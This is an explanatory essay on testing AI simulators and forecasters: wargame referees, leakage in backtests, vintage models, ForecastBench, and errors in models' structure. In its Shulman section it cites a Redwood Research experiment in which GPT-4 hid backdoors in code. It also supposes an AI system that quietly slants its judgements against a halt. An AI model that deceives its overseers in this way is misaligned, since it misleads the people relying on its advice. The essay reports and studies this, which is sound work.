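Wargamers have disagreed for two centuries about how much freedom a referee should have. In the 1820s, players of the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel settled battles with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many referees were using their own judgement instead, because the tables were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, tested how the same choice affects AI referees.

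Epstein used an exercise about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, with roles such as the AI company, the investigators and a regulator. The players followed fixed scripts. In nine games they attempted 378 actions, and for each one they stated a chance of success and listed points for and against. The referee used these to set a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determined whether the action succeeded. Epstein then changed only the referee, keeping the same actions and die rolls.

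In one case a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The written rules set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could set the target itself, it chose 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed on the same roll.

Referees were much more consistent when they had less freedom. When Epstein reran the referees that started from the target in the written rules and could adjust it, Anthropic's Opus 5 changed 2.9% of the outcomes and Gemini 6.1%. Without the rules to start from, they changed 15.9% and 13.5%. Switching from one company's model to the other's changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

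The overall success rate did not show most of these changes. Under the written rules, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the outcomes, but the number of successes rose only to 279 because many of the reversals cancelled out.

Some of the reversals changed the exercise's published findings. In the published results, a new generation of AI agents took up the work of the agents behind the attack in six of the nine games. With the panel as referee, they did so in all nine. This result depended on only 15 rulings, and every AI referee that Epstein ran twice gave a different total the second time. The finding that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every referee, except in one repeat run, where it held in eight. Epstein recommends counting how many rulings a conclusion depends on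 before arguing about which model should be the referee.

The panel's answers did not help identify which rulings were unreliable. Rulings on which its members disagreed widely were no more likely to differ from the written rules than the others. Members could also answer that they were not sure, but none did so in 1,511 individual rulings.

Epstein measured the rulings' consistency, not their accuracy, because nobody knows the correct ruling for an invented action. Epstein, who belongs to the project that built the exercise, hasn't yet compared the AI rulings with those of human referees. A referee that always overestimated the effect of smuggled chips by the same amount would score perfectly on his test. It would also do more harm in a large simulation than an erratic referee would, because erratic errors partly cancel out over hundreds of games while a constant bias remains.

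His results suggest a sensible way to divide the work. For the halt, analysts could write fixed rules for anything they can calculate, such as how many chips a company has left. An AI referee could then adjust rulings on less certain matters within set limits, and give its reasons. If the halt fails in the games mainly through smuggling, the analysts should check how many rulings on smuggling contributed to that result and have people who know the trade review them.

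### Global 21 and the work of analysis

The US Naval War College tried using AI as an analyst in Global 21, the largest wargame in the college's history. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that more than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. People made the decisions and refereed, with help from computer models that calculated whether forces could find and track certain ships.

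An AI system from the Air Force read the game's records during play and proposed findings. The college kept these separate from the human analysts' findings and then compared them. Compton and colleagues conclude that such tools are getting better but can't yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools had trouble recognising which decisions mattered, combining information from different sources, and telling important events from the background noise of combat. The college could use only the AI systems available on its secure network, so newer commercial models might do better.

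The technology also increased the number of people the game needed. The college had to find extra computing equipment, technical specialists and space. The game was about much larger decisions, but the computer models required details such as a ship's exact course and speed, so some players had to act as watch officers and supply them. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to shape a game around what their models can process. A game about the halt could have the same problem if its model of the chip supply needed weekly figures for every data centre. The players might spend the afternoon estimating chip numbers instead of deciding whether to trust the rival's offer of inspections.

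A fully automated simulation would depend even more on AI analysis. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. At that rate, 300 games about the halt would produce around 11 million words, far more than a ministry's staff could read. If the model that analyzed them had also played the actors and refereed, it might overlook the same possibilities it had overlooked during the games.

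### What many runs of one model can add

Running one model hundreds of times shows which responses are common and which are rare within the assumptions of the game. Analysts can also change one thing at a time, such as the deadline or the rival's stated aim. A rare response may be the most useful. If a simulated company avoids a halt on training in 3 runs out of 500 by calling the work "testing", an official can check whether the law allows this and fix the wording if it does.

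However, the runs share one model's biases, so they are not independent evidence. If the simulated rival rejects the halt in all 500 runs, the analyst still has only one model's answer. The War on the Rocks essay compares the model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which weighing the same steak again would not reveal. Human players have biases too, but not all the same ones, so adding different players can offset some of them.

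Using models from several companies helps somewhat. Payne's three models behaved very differently in the same roles, so an analyst who had used only one would have mistaken its tendencies for features of a nuclear crisis. Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because the companies train them on many of the same texts. If Panda and Reddie are right about the books on nuclear strategy, all the models could share a bias.

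The essay recommends varying the models and their instructions, and checking the results against evidence from outside the models. To check simulations of the halt, a ministry could ask experienced diplomats to play a few of the same games. If the diplomats playing the rival accept inspections in two games out of ten, while the models never do in 500, the analysts have good reason to think the models' range of responses is too narrow.

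## Testing a simulator of events that have never happened

Experienced diplomats can show that a simulated rival is too rigid, but they have never seen a training halt either. The government has to decide on the halt long before anyone can compare a simulation of 2030 with the real outcome. Until then, trust in the simulator has to rest on how accurately it answers questions about other past or near-future events.

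### Backtests and leakage

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past events, using only what people knew beforehand. An analyst might give a simulator the news up to the end of 2021, ask how European governments would respond if Russia invaded Ukraine, and compare the answer with what those governments did. Some forecasting firms already improve their AI systems this way. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they give a system snapshots of past data, rerun the same questions with different instructions and learn from the mistakes. Human forecasters can't do this because they can't forget what happened and try again.

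The main threat to a backtest is leakage, in which a model has information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. A language model trained on text from 2024 has processed thousands of articles about the sanctions on Russia. The analyst can withhold those articles during the test, but can't remove what the model learned from them in training.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for leakage by searching for forecasts that were too good to be honest. They split an outcome Y into two parts:

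Y = μ + ε

Here μ is the best forecast possible from the information available at the time, and ε (epsilon) is the part of the outcome that can't be predicted from that information. A forecast that uses only that information can't be correlated with ε. If a model's forecasts are correlated with ε, the model must be using information that wasn't available at the time.

In one test, researchers gave a language model transcripts of calls between companies and investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to list each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. In another test, they asked a model to pick the winners of close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. Researchers commonly treat such results as unpredictable, yet the model was right 70–80% of the time in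 races with margins between 0.5% and 2%. A model that guessed at random whenever it couldn't recall the result would need to recall 40–60% of the results to score that well.

The model still leaked later information when Sarkar and Vafa told it not to use any. When they removed company names from the transcripts, models could still identify 70% of the companies. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned later. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that the estimated chance that a model had absorbed an outcome was clearly above zero for dates covered by its training data, then fell almost to zero immediately afterwards.

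Test questions can also give away their answers, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains. In 2021, nobody knew whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. But a forecaster who knows that the examiner already has the answer in 2025 can deduce that it is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way.

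Search tools can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. The search engine had probably learned from later events which old pages people would find interesting. An AI forecaster using it would have received a hint about the pandemic even though every page was old.

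Leakage is especially misleading in a simulation. A model trained on the history of a crisis can replay each government's decisions convincingly, and an analyst might conclude that it has learned how governments behave. The model can't simulate the halt this way, because the halt has never happened and there are no recorded decisions to replay.

### Shulman's route from old questions to new ones

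Shulman described a way around the lack of direct tests in the 80,000 Hours interview. His argument has three premises.

1. Researchers can find rules of reasoning that succeed on past questions that were hard at the time.
2. The rules still lead to true answers when an AI system follows them while trying to deceive.
3. Rules that pass both tests will also work on new questions whose answers nobody knows.

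One such rule is to write down a hypothesis before looking at the data. Another is to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side. Shulman said only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other scientists repeat them. Some journals now accept studies before the results are in, and those studies hold up about as often as they should. He wants the rules to be as few and simple as possible, so that nobody can hide the answers in them.

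The first premise runs into the shortage of history that Shulman himself points out. Big surprises are rare, and many are related. If researchers train a model on whether there was a recession in 2008, they also give it information about unemployment and health in the following years, so those can no longer serve as fresh tests. A standard formula shows how much relatedness costs. If n questions all have correlation ρ (rho) with one another, they contain about as much information as

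n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred questions are worth about five independent ones, and a million are still worth only five. Shulman notes that forecasts about the lives of a million workers would be much more independent. But success at predicting who changes jobs says little about whether a model can predict what a rival state will do.

Searching for good rules makes the shortage worse. Suppose researchers try 1,000 sets of rules on ten past surprises, each with a yes-or-no answer. Even if every set does no better than tossing a coin, there is a 62% chance that at least one will get all ten right. Keeping the rules simple helps, because it limits how many sets there are to try.

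Tests made up of related questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025, and who thinks the presidential election is a coin toss. If the forecaster answers every question as if one candidate will win, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of coming top than if they gave honest probabilities. The winner of a test that covers only one period may therefore have made one lucky guess.

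The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from programming. Shulman cited an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in computer programs while the researchers tried to get working programs without any. Their methods helped but did not catch every backdoor. Programmers can run a program to see what it does, but nobody can test a claim about 2030 that way. An AI system that wanted a government to reject the halt could follow every rule and still slant fifty judgements slightly towards that outcome. Even a system that passed the test, and so showed it was honest, could still be wrong.

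In his third premise, Shulman expects AI systems that follow well-tested rules to handle difficult topics better than people do now, probably much better, but he doesn't promise that they will be right. This improvement is plausible and would matter to a government choosing between such a system and its usual advisers. But better reasoning can't supply missing facts, such as how long a rival would need to catch up. Rules can also succeed for reasons that stop applying. The rule "Expect a treaty to take years" would do well when tested on the past century, but might fail once AI systems can draft a treaty and check compliance in days.

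Shulman suggested testing the premise by checking whether a system could forecast quantum mechanics, or even modern AI, from everything people knew in 1900. Both were once new, so success would be evidence that the rules transfer to new questions. The test requires a capable model trained on no text about either.

### Models that stop at 1930

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed building vintage language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date. A model with a 2019 cutoff would have no information about COVID-19. Evans is more interested in whether it could have predicted the next six months of the pandemic as reports came in than in whether it would have foreseen the outbreak. Human forecasters often got those months wrong. A model with a 1989 cutoff could be tested on reinventing the web or blockchains, and one with a 1600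 cutoff on finding Newton's laws.

The obstacles are the shortage of old text and the cost of training. Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words and more than $200 million for training. He suggests training a weak model on the small amount of old text available and having it write paraphrases to train a stronger one. He accepts that some leakage will always remain, because what survives from the past depends on what later generations cared about.

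*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest vintage models so far. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions.

To see how Talkie responded to the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was according to the model. A text to which the model assigns probability p has a surprise of −log₂(p) bits. Dividing this surprise by the text's length in bytes, roughly its number of characters, makes long and short descriptions comparable. For a description of 100 characters, an extra 0.1 bits per byte means that the text's probability is about a thousand times lower.

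Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with 2,344 Wikipedia events, using their own model, whose training text stops in 1913, as well as Talkie and other vintage models. Surprise rose again around each model's cutoff. It stayed flat for a modern model that had probably read about all the events, so the rise can't simply mean that recent events are harder to describe.

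However, a description can be surprising because of its wording, even if the event was foreseeable. Talkie might assign a low probability to a sentence about a moon landing because of the landing or because of the word "NASA". The measure also relies on a description written after the event, whereas a forecaster has to think of the possibility first.

Later knowledge leaked into Talkie even though Levine and colleagues filtered its training text for anachronisms. It could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and it could give some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the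 library catalogue had dated by their first issue.

Modern AI tools can contaminate a vintage model too. Levine and colleagues found that the newest systems for reading scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts, so they used older, less accurate systems. They also used a current Claude model to judge Talkie's answers during its conversation training. After that training, an earlier version of Talkie answered in lists, like a modern chatbot.

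Luo and colleagues tested how much later information had leaked into the models by asking them about individual events. The conversational version of Talkie gave the right year and correct further details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and for none of the 1,025 events after it. When they ignored the year, about nine of the later events (0.9%) counted as leaks. These figures are only partly reassuring, because Talkie also failed on two-thirds of the events before its cutoff, so it may have absorbed later facts that it failed to produce when asked.

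Nobody appears to have run Shulman's test on a vintage model yet. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at the helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or the photocopying patent of 1942, but they report no results. In their closest experiment, vintage models that were given a few examples could write some very simple computer programs. In the most impressive case, Talkie was given a program that encoded a message and wrote the program to decode it, which required changing a plus sign to a minus.

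Talkie's developers planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. So far, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page on Hugging Face lists only models with 13 billion parameters, and in September *Time Machine Experiments* still counted Talkie among the largest of its kind. Luo and colleagues found that Talkie scored 49.8% on a common test of everyday reasoning, about the same as a much smaller model from 2019.

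Some models also have recent cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a Polish-language vintage model, reports that the ChronoGPT family has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The largest models in such yearly series have 4 billion parameters. An analyst can therefore run a fairly clean backtest on a weak model or a contaminated backtest on a strong model, but neither shows how well a strong model would forecast something new.

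### AI forecasters against people

Researchers can avoid most leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet and waiting for the answers. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this continuously. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark combines market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, with dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict.

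The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench converts this to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

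Earlier in 2026, superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, still clearly led AI systems. They scored 80.3 on market questions, and the nearest AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. A test comparing the accuracy of Cassi AI's system with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain the remaining difference. This doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate, and the institute warns that the scores may shift as more questions resolve.

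Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are being compared with human results from two years ago. The firm also notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time spans and the dataset type. The second objection matters more for the halt, because a government is unlikely to need short-term forecasts of figures such as share prices.

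Market questions have their own weakness because forecasters are given the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters' answers with that price. Among forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than if they had copied it. None clearly beat it after Dominus adjusted for the number of forecasters tested, though one of Cassi's systems and the superforecasters came closest. Much of a good score on these questions may therefore come from the crowd that set the price.

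AI systems have also begun to win live forecasting competitions. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, covers topics such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict new data centres. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen withdraws his 2025 view that such systems were far from human level. He still compares the tournament results to exhibition matches, and he attributes the systems' success mainly to their ability to do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

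This progress bears on a claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that AI has little room to beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because much of the error comes from chance and good forecasters are already close to the limit. In Sarkar and Vafa's terms, most of the error that remains is ε.

Parity with superforecasters is roughly what we would expect if the limit is real, so it doesn't refute the claim. One Cup doesn't refute it either, because the winner beat individual entrants over a single summer. A clear and lasting lead over teams of trained forecasters would be strong evidence against it. Some evidence suggests that skill can improve forecasts a lot. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters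 could at 60 days. That result shows how far ordinary forecasters were from the limit, but it doesn't tell us how much the best ones can still improve.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Most of these scores are for plain predictions, such as whether a law will pass by June. A government comparing plans needs conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival will stop its training if the government orders a halt. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts there thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. A new test is under way.

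Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that the warning sign is equally likely to be alarming or ambiguous. The government orders a halt in 80% of the alarming cases and 20% of the ambiguous ones. The rival stops its own training in 60% of the alarming cases and 10% of the ambiguous ones, whatever the government does. An accurate forecaster would say that the rival has a 50% chance of stopping if the government orders a halt, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The halt has no effect on the rival in this example, but it appears to add 30 percentage points because an alarming sign makes both decisions more likely.

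A simulation can avoid this mistake by holding the warning sign fixed and changing only the government's choice. Scoring the simulation is harder, because the government will either order the halt or not, and no one will see what the other choice would have led to.

### How forecasts about AI have done

Forecasts about AI are closer in subject to the halt, and they have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The group later graded its own predictions and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of the scenario's developments would take a little over three.

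The Forecasting Research Institute found the opposite error among the experts it surveys regularly. Their median forecasts for AI's benchmark scores were too low, and the institute concluded that the typical expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group in the survey, but the institute announced likely parity five months later. Metaculus (2026) did better, also in February, by extending current trends. These suggested that AI would overtake the platform's wider community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

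These results give little reason to prefer one group's view of 2030. They cover a year or two in which most measures of AI rose together, so a forecaster who misjudged the overall pace would have been wrong about nearly all of them in the same direction. Benchmark scores are also much easier to forecast than government reactions, so a group could predict every score in 2027 correctly and still not know whether a halt would hold.

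### From next month to 2030

A good record on frequent short-term questions is a reason to trust a forecaster on similar ones. A government planning the halt has many such questions, such as whether chip exports will fall next quarter or whether a rival's parliament will pass its own law by March. AI forecasts on these questions could supply the starting conditions for a simulation and help inspectors watch the signposts. For a question about 2030, the same record is a reason to prefer that forecaster to one with no record, but it doesn't show that the forecaster's probabilities are accurate.

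Forecasts of rare events are the hardest to check. Suppose a system gives a series of disasters a 1% chance each, and the government worries that the true figure is 3%. Ruling out 3% with 95% confidence takes about 100 independent forecasts with no disaster. Made one after another, these would take two years if each covered a week, but five centuries if each covered five years. The government could ask many five-year questions at once, but the results would not be independent, because they would all depend on the same five years of history.

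A government can still learn something sooner by writing down what its simulation predicts for the next few months and scoring those predictions. If they fail, that is a good reason to distrust the rest of the run. Early success is weaker evidence, because models with completely different forecasts for 2030 may have the same forecast for next spring. In the simplest model of AI progress, if the first doubling of software takes six months, the second takes a little over five months when r is 1.2 and about seven when r is 0.8. Measurement error could easily hide that gap of less than two months, yet the tenth doubling comes about nine years later when r is 0.8 than when it is 1.2.

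## Errors in the model itself

A simulation can pass every early test and still mispredict 2030 because its model has the wrong form. The harm from such a structural error depends partly on which questions analysts use the model to answer, as two calculations about nuclear weapons show.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that this was very unlikely. But when the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

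Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report a year later. The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy, so they compared the two rates. In their most pessimistic version, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided. For the energy loss, they counted the X-rays that hot electrons give off, which escape because air is transparent to them.

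The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature considered. The ratio of losses to gains, called the "safety factor", fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 just beyond 10 million electronvolts, according to a passage Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. That temperature is more than 100 billion degrees, whereas a real explosion heats the air to a few million. Experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory later found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed, so the real margin was even wider.

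The report left out a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the conclusion about whether the air would ignite, but it would have mattered to anyone using the same model to study contamination.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers' best guess had been 6, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the forecast as 6 to 7 megatons and reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, reaching islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

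Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual historical explanation for the error false. In that explanation, the designers overlooked how much lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would add to the explosion. Scientists did know little about lithium-7 at the time, and their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Bates and Chadwick's laboratory, Los Alamos, recalculated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory got similar results using that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the error came from the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but say that nobody may ever fully understand the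 cause.

If the new calculations are right, designers who had treated lithium-7 perfectly would still have predicted far too small an explosion. That would contradict the older account, which implied that a more careful list of reactions would have prevented the error.

The atmosphere calculation could tolerate more error than the Bravo forecast. If nitrogen had fused 50% faster than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed, their answer would have been the same. A 50% error in the Bravo forecast would have turned 6 megatons into 9, which was outside the designers' range. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to establish which of two rates was larger, and where figures were uncertain, they chose values that exaggerated the danger. The Bravo designers had to predict the yield itself, and a best guess may err on the dangerous side.

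A government can sometimes make its question more like the first one. Analysts could ask whether a halt would allow at least six months of safety work even if smuggling and rivals' progress were as bad as any credible expert claims, rather than how many months it would allow. If the answer is yes, the exact number matters much less. This works only when the true value is far from the threshold. It wouldn't work for the returns to AI research, because published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. It also protects only against dangers for which someone has thought to assume the worst.

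### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability is conditional on the calculation being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for a catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of a flaw. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound.

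Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the report's authors refined their one in a billion to one in a trillion. For the same reason, a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰, which *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) takes from a recorded talk, says very little about the total risk.

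One in a thousand is not a high estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. They also discuss a safety argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven, which put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one in ten thousand chance of error at each would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

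The argument did have a flaw. It relied on natural collisions in space never having destroyed the Earth or the Moon, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had destroyed the Earth. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and corrected for it. Their new estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The term P(X|not A) allows for cases like this, where a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

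An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise, so the objection that a flaw could just as well mean a lower risk is fair for a forecast of 50% but not for this one. A more serious objection is that someone has to guess the formula's two most important numbers. If each guess in the example could be ten times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand. The formula is therefore much more useful for casting doubt on "one in a billion" than for finding a better estimate.

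Models of politics fail far more often than one time in a thousand. Suppose a simulation gives a one in 10,000 chance that the halt provokes a war, but analysts think there is a one in five chance that the simulation is seriously wrong about how rivals behave, and a 1% chance of war if it is. The overall chance of war is then about 0.2%, or 21 times the simulated figure. If the simulation instead gave a 30% chance that a rival joins the halt, the same one in five chance of failure could move that forecast by at most 14 percentage points, to 44%. That change might matter a lot, but it is proportionally far smaller than the change in the war estimate.

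Ord and colleagues also say an argument can fail in three ways: its theory may be inadequate, its model may apply the theory poorly, or its calculations may contain mistakes. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation mistake, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric. As an example of a bad model, Ord and colleagues give Castle Bravo, using the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected.

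In a simulation of the halt, the theory might have a 90% chance of being sound, the model a 70% chance if the theory holds, and the code a 95% chance. The chance that all three are sound would then be about 60%. If AI programmers removed every mistake from the code, it would rise to only 63%.

### Errors in the starting point

A model with exactly the right form can also go wrong, if small errors in its starting conditions grow. Suppose the error doubles at a fixed interval. An initial error e becomes e × 2ⁿ after n intervals, so the forecast reaches some useless level of error, E, after

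n = log₂(E/e)

intervals. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds log₂(1,000), or about ten intervals. If errors double every two days, the forecaster gains about 20 days.

For weather, the gain may be smaller. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the gains keep halving, from four days to two to one, they can never total more than eight days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

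Weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points, and trust the forecast more when the runs stay close together. An analyst could do the same with a simulation of the halt, changing which company first reports the warning sign or which minister hears of it first. If such details regularly decide whether the halt survives, nobody should expect to forecast its fate in detail. No one has measured how long political errors take to double, and the time may not be constant.

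### Errors in the equations

Varying the starting point doesn't show what happens if the equations are slightly wrong. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) studies this with a model of fish in a pond. In a version of their example, p is the fish population as a share of the most the pond can hold, and q = p(1 − p). The model's rule for next year's p is 4q, while the true rule is 3.92q + 0.32q². Starting from the same population, the two rules give results that never differ by more than 0.005 after one year.

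| Year | Model | True population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

By year 8 the model predicts that the pond is less than half full when the pond is in fact almost at its limit, even though the modeller knew the starting population exactly. Frigg and colleagues then started from a range of populations and compared the probabilities that the two rules produced. The model's probabilities could soon be badly misleading, and a bookmaker who used them to set odds risked ruin. Some philosophers call this sensitivity to the form of a model the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to starting conditions.

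*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model is perfect, and describes two ways out of it. One is to compare forecasts repeatedly with new outcomes, as weather services do daily. Where that is impossible, experts have to judge how adequate the model is for the question and say openly how likely it is to fail.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments*, reply that the fish example proves much less than it seems to. Its rule was chosen because it behaves wildly, so it can't establish that climate models do. Climate scientists also ask broader questions than the bookmaker does, such as how much the planet will warm on average, and an error that ruins a detailed forecast may hardly affect a broad one. In their view, a critic has to show that a particular model is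 unreliable for a particular use, and pointing to a general possibility of error is an idle argument.

The reply is persuasive for climate science, because the models start from well-tested physics and scientists can compare them with a long record of observations. A simulation of the halt has neither advantage, so its developers can't ask critics to prove that it is unreliable. They can still follow the other half of the reply and use the simulation for broad questions. It is a safer guide to whether an inspection agreement makes the halt last longer than to which month the halt will collapse.

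### Can AI see further ahead?

Weather forecasting is the best test of whether AI can push back a limit on prediction. Machine-learned weather models find patterns in decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the leading conventional model on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Those forecasts ran up to ten days ahead, so the improvement was within the two-week limit.

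Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, claim that the limit is wrong. For twice-daily forecasts through 2020, they used GraphCast to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would make each forecast match the weather that followed. These changes reduced ten-day errors by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

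No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather. The result concerns what might be possible with near-perfect measurements. The adjustments may also have partly cancelled GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the measurements. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same adjusted starting points to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Its errors fell by at most 21%, with the largest reduction at four days.

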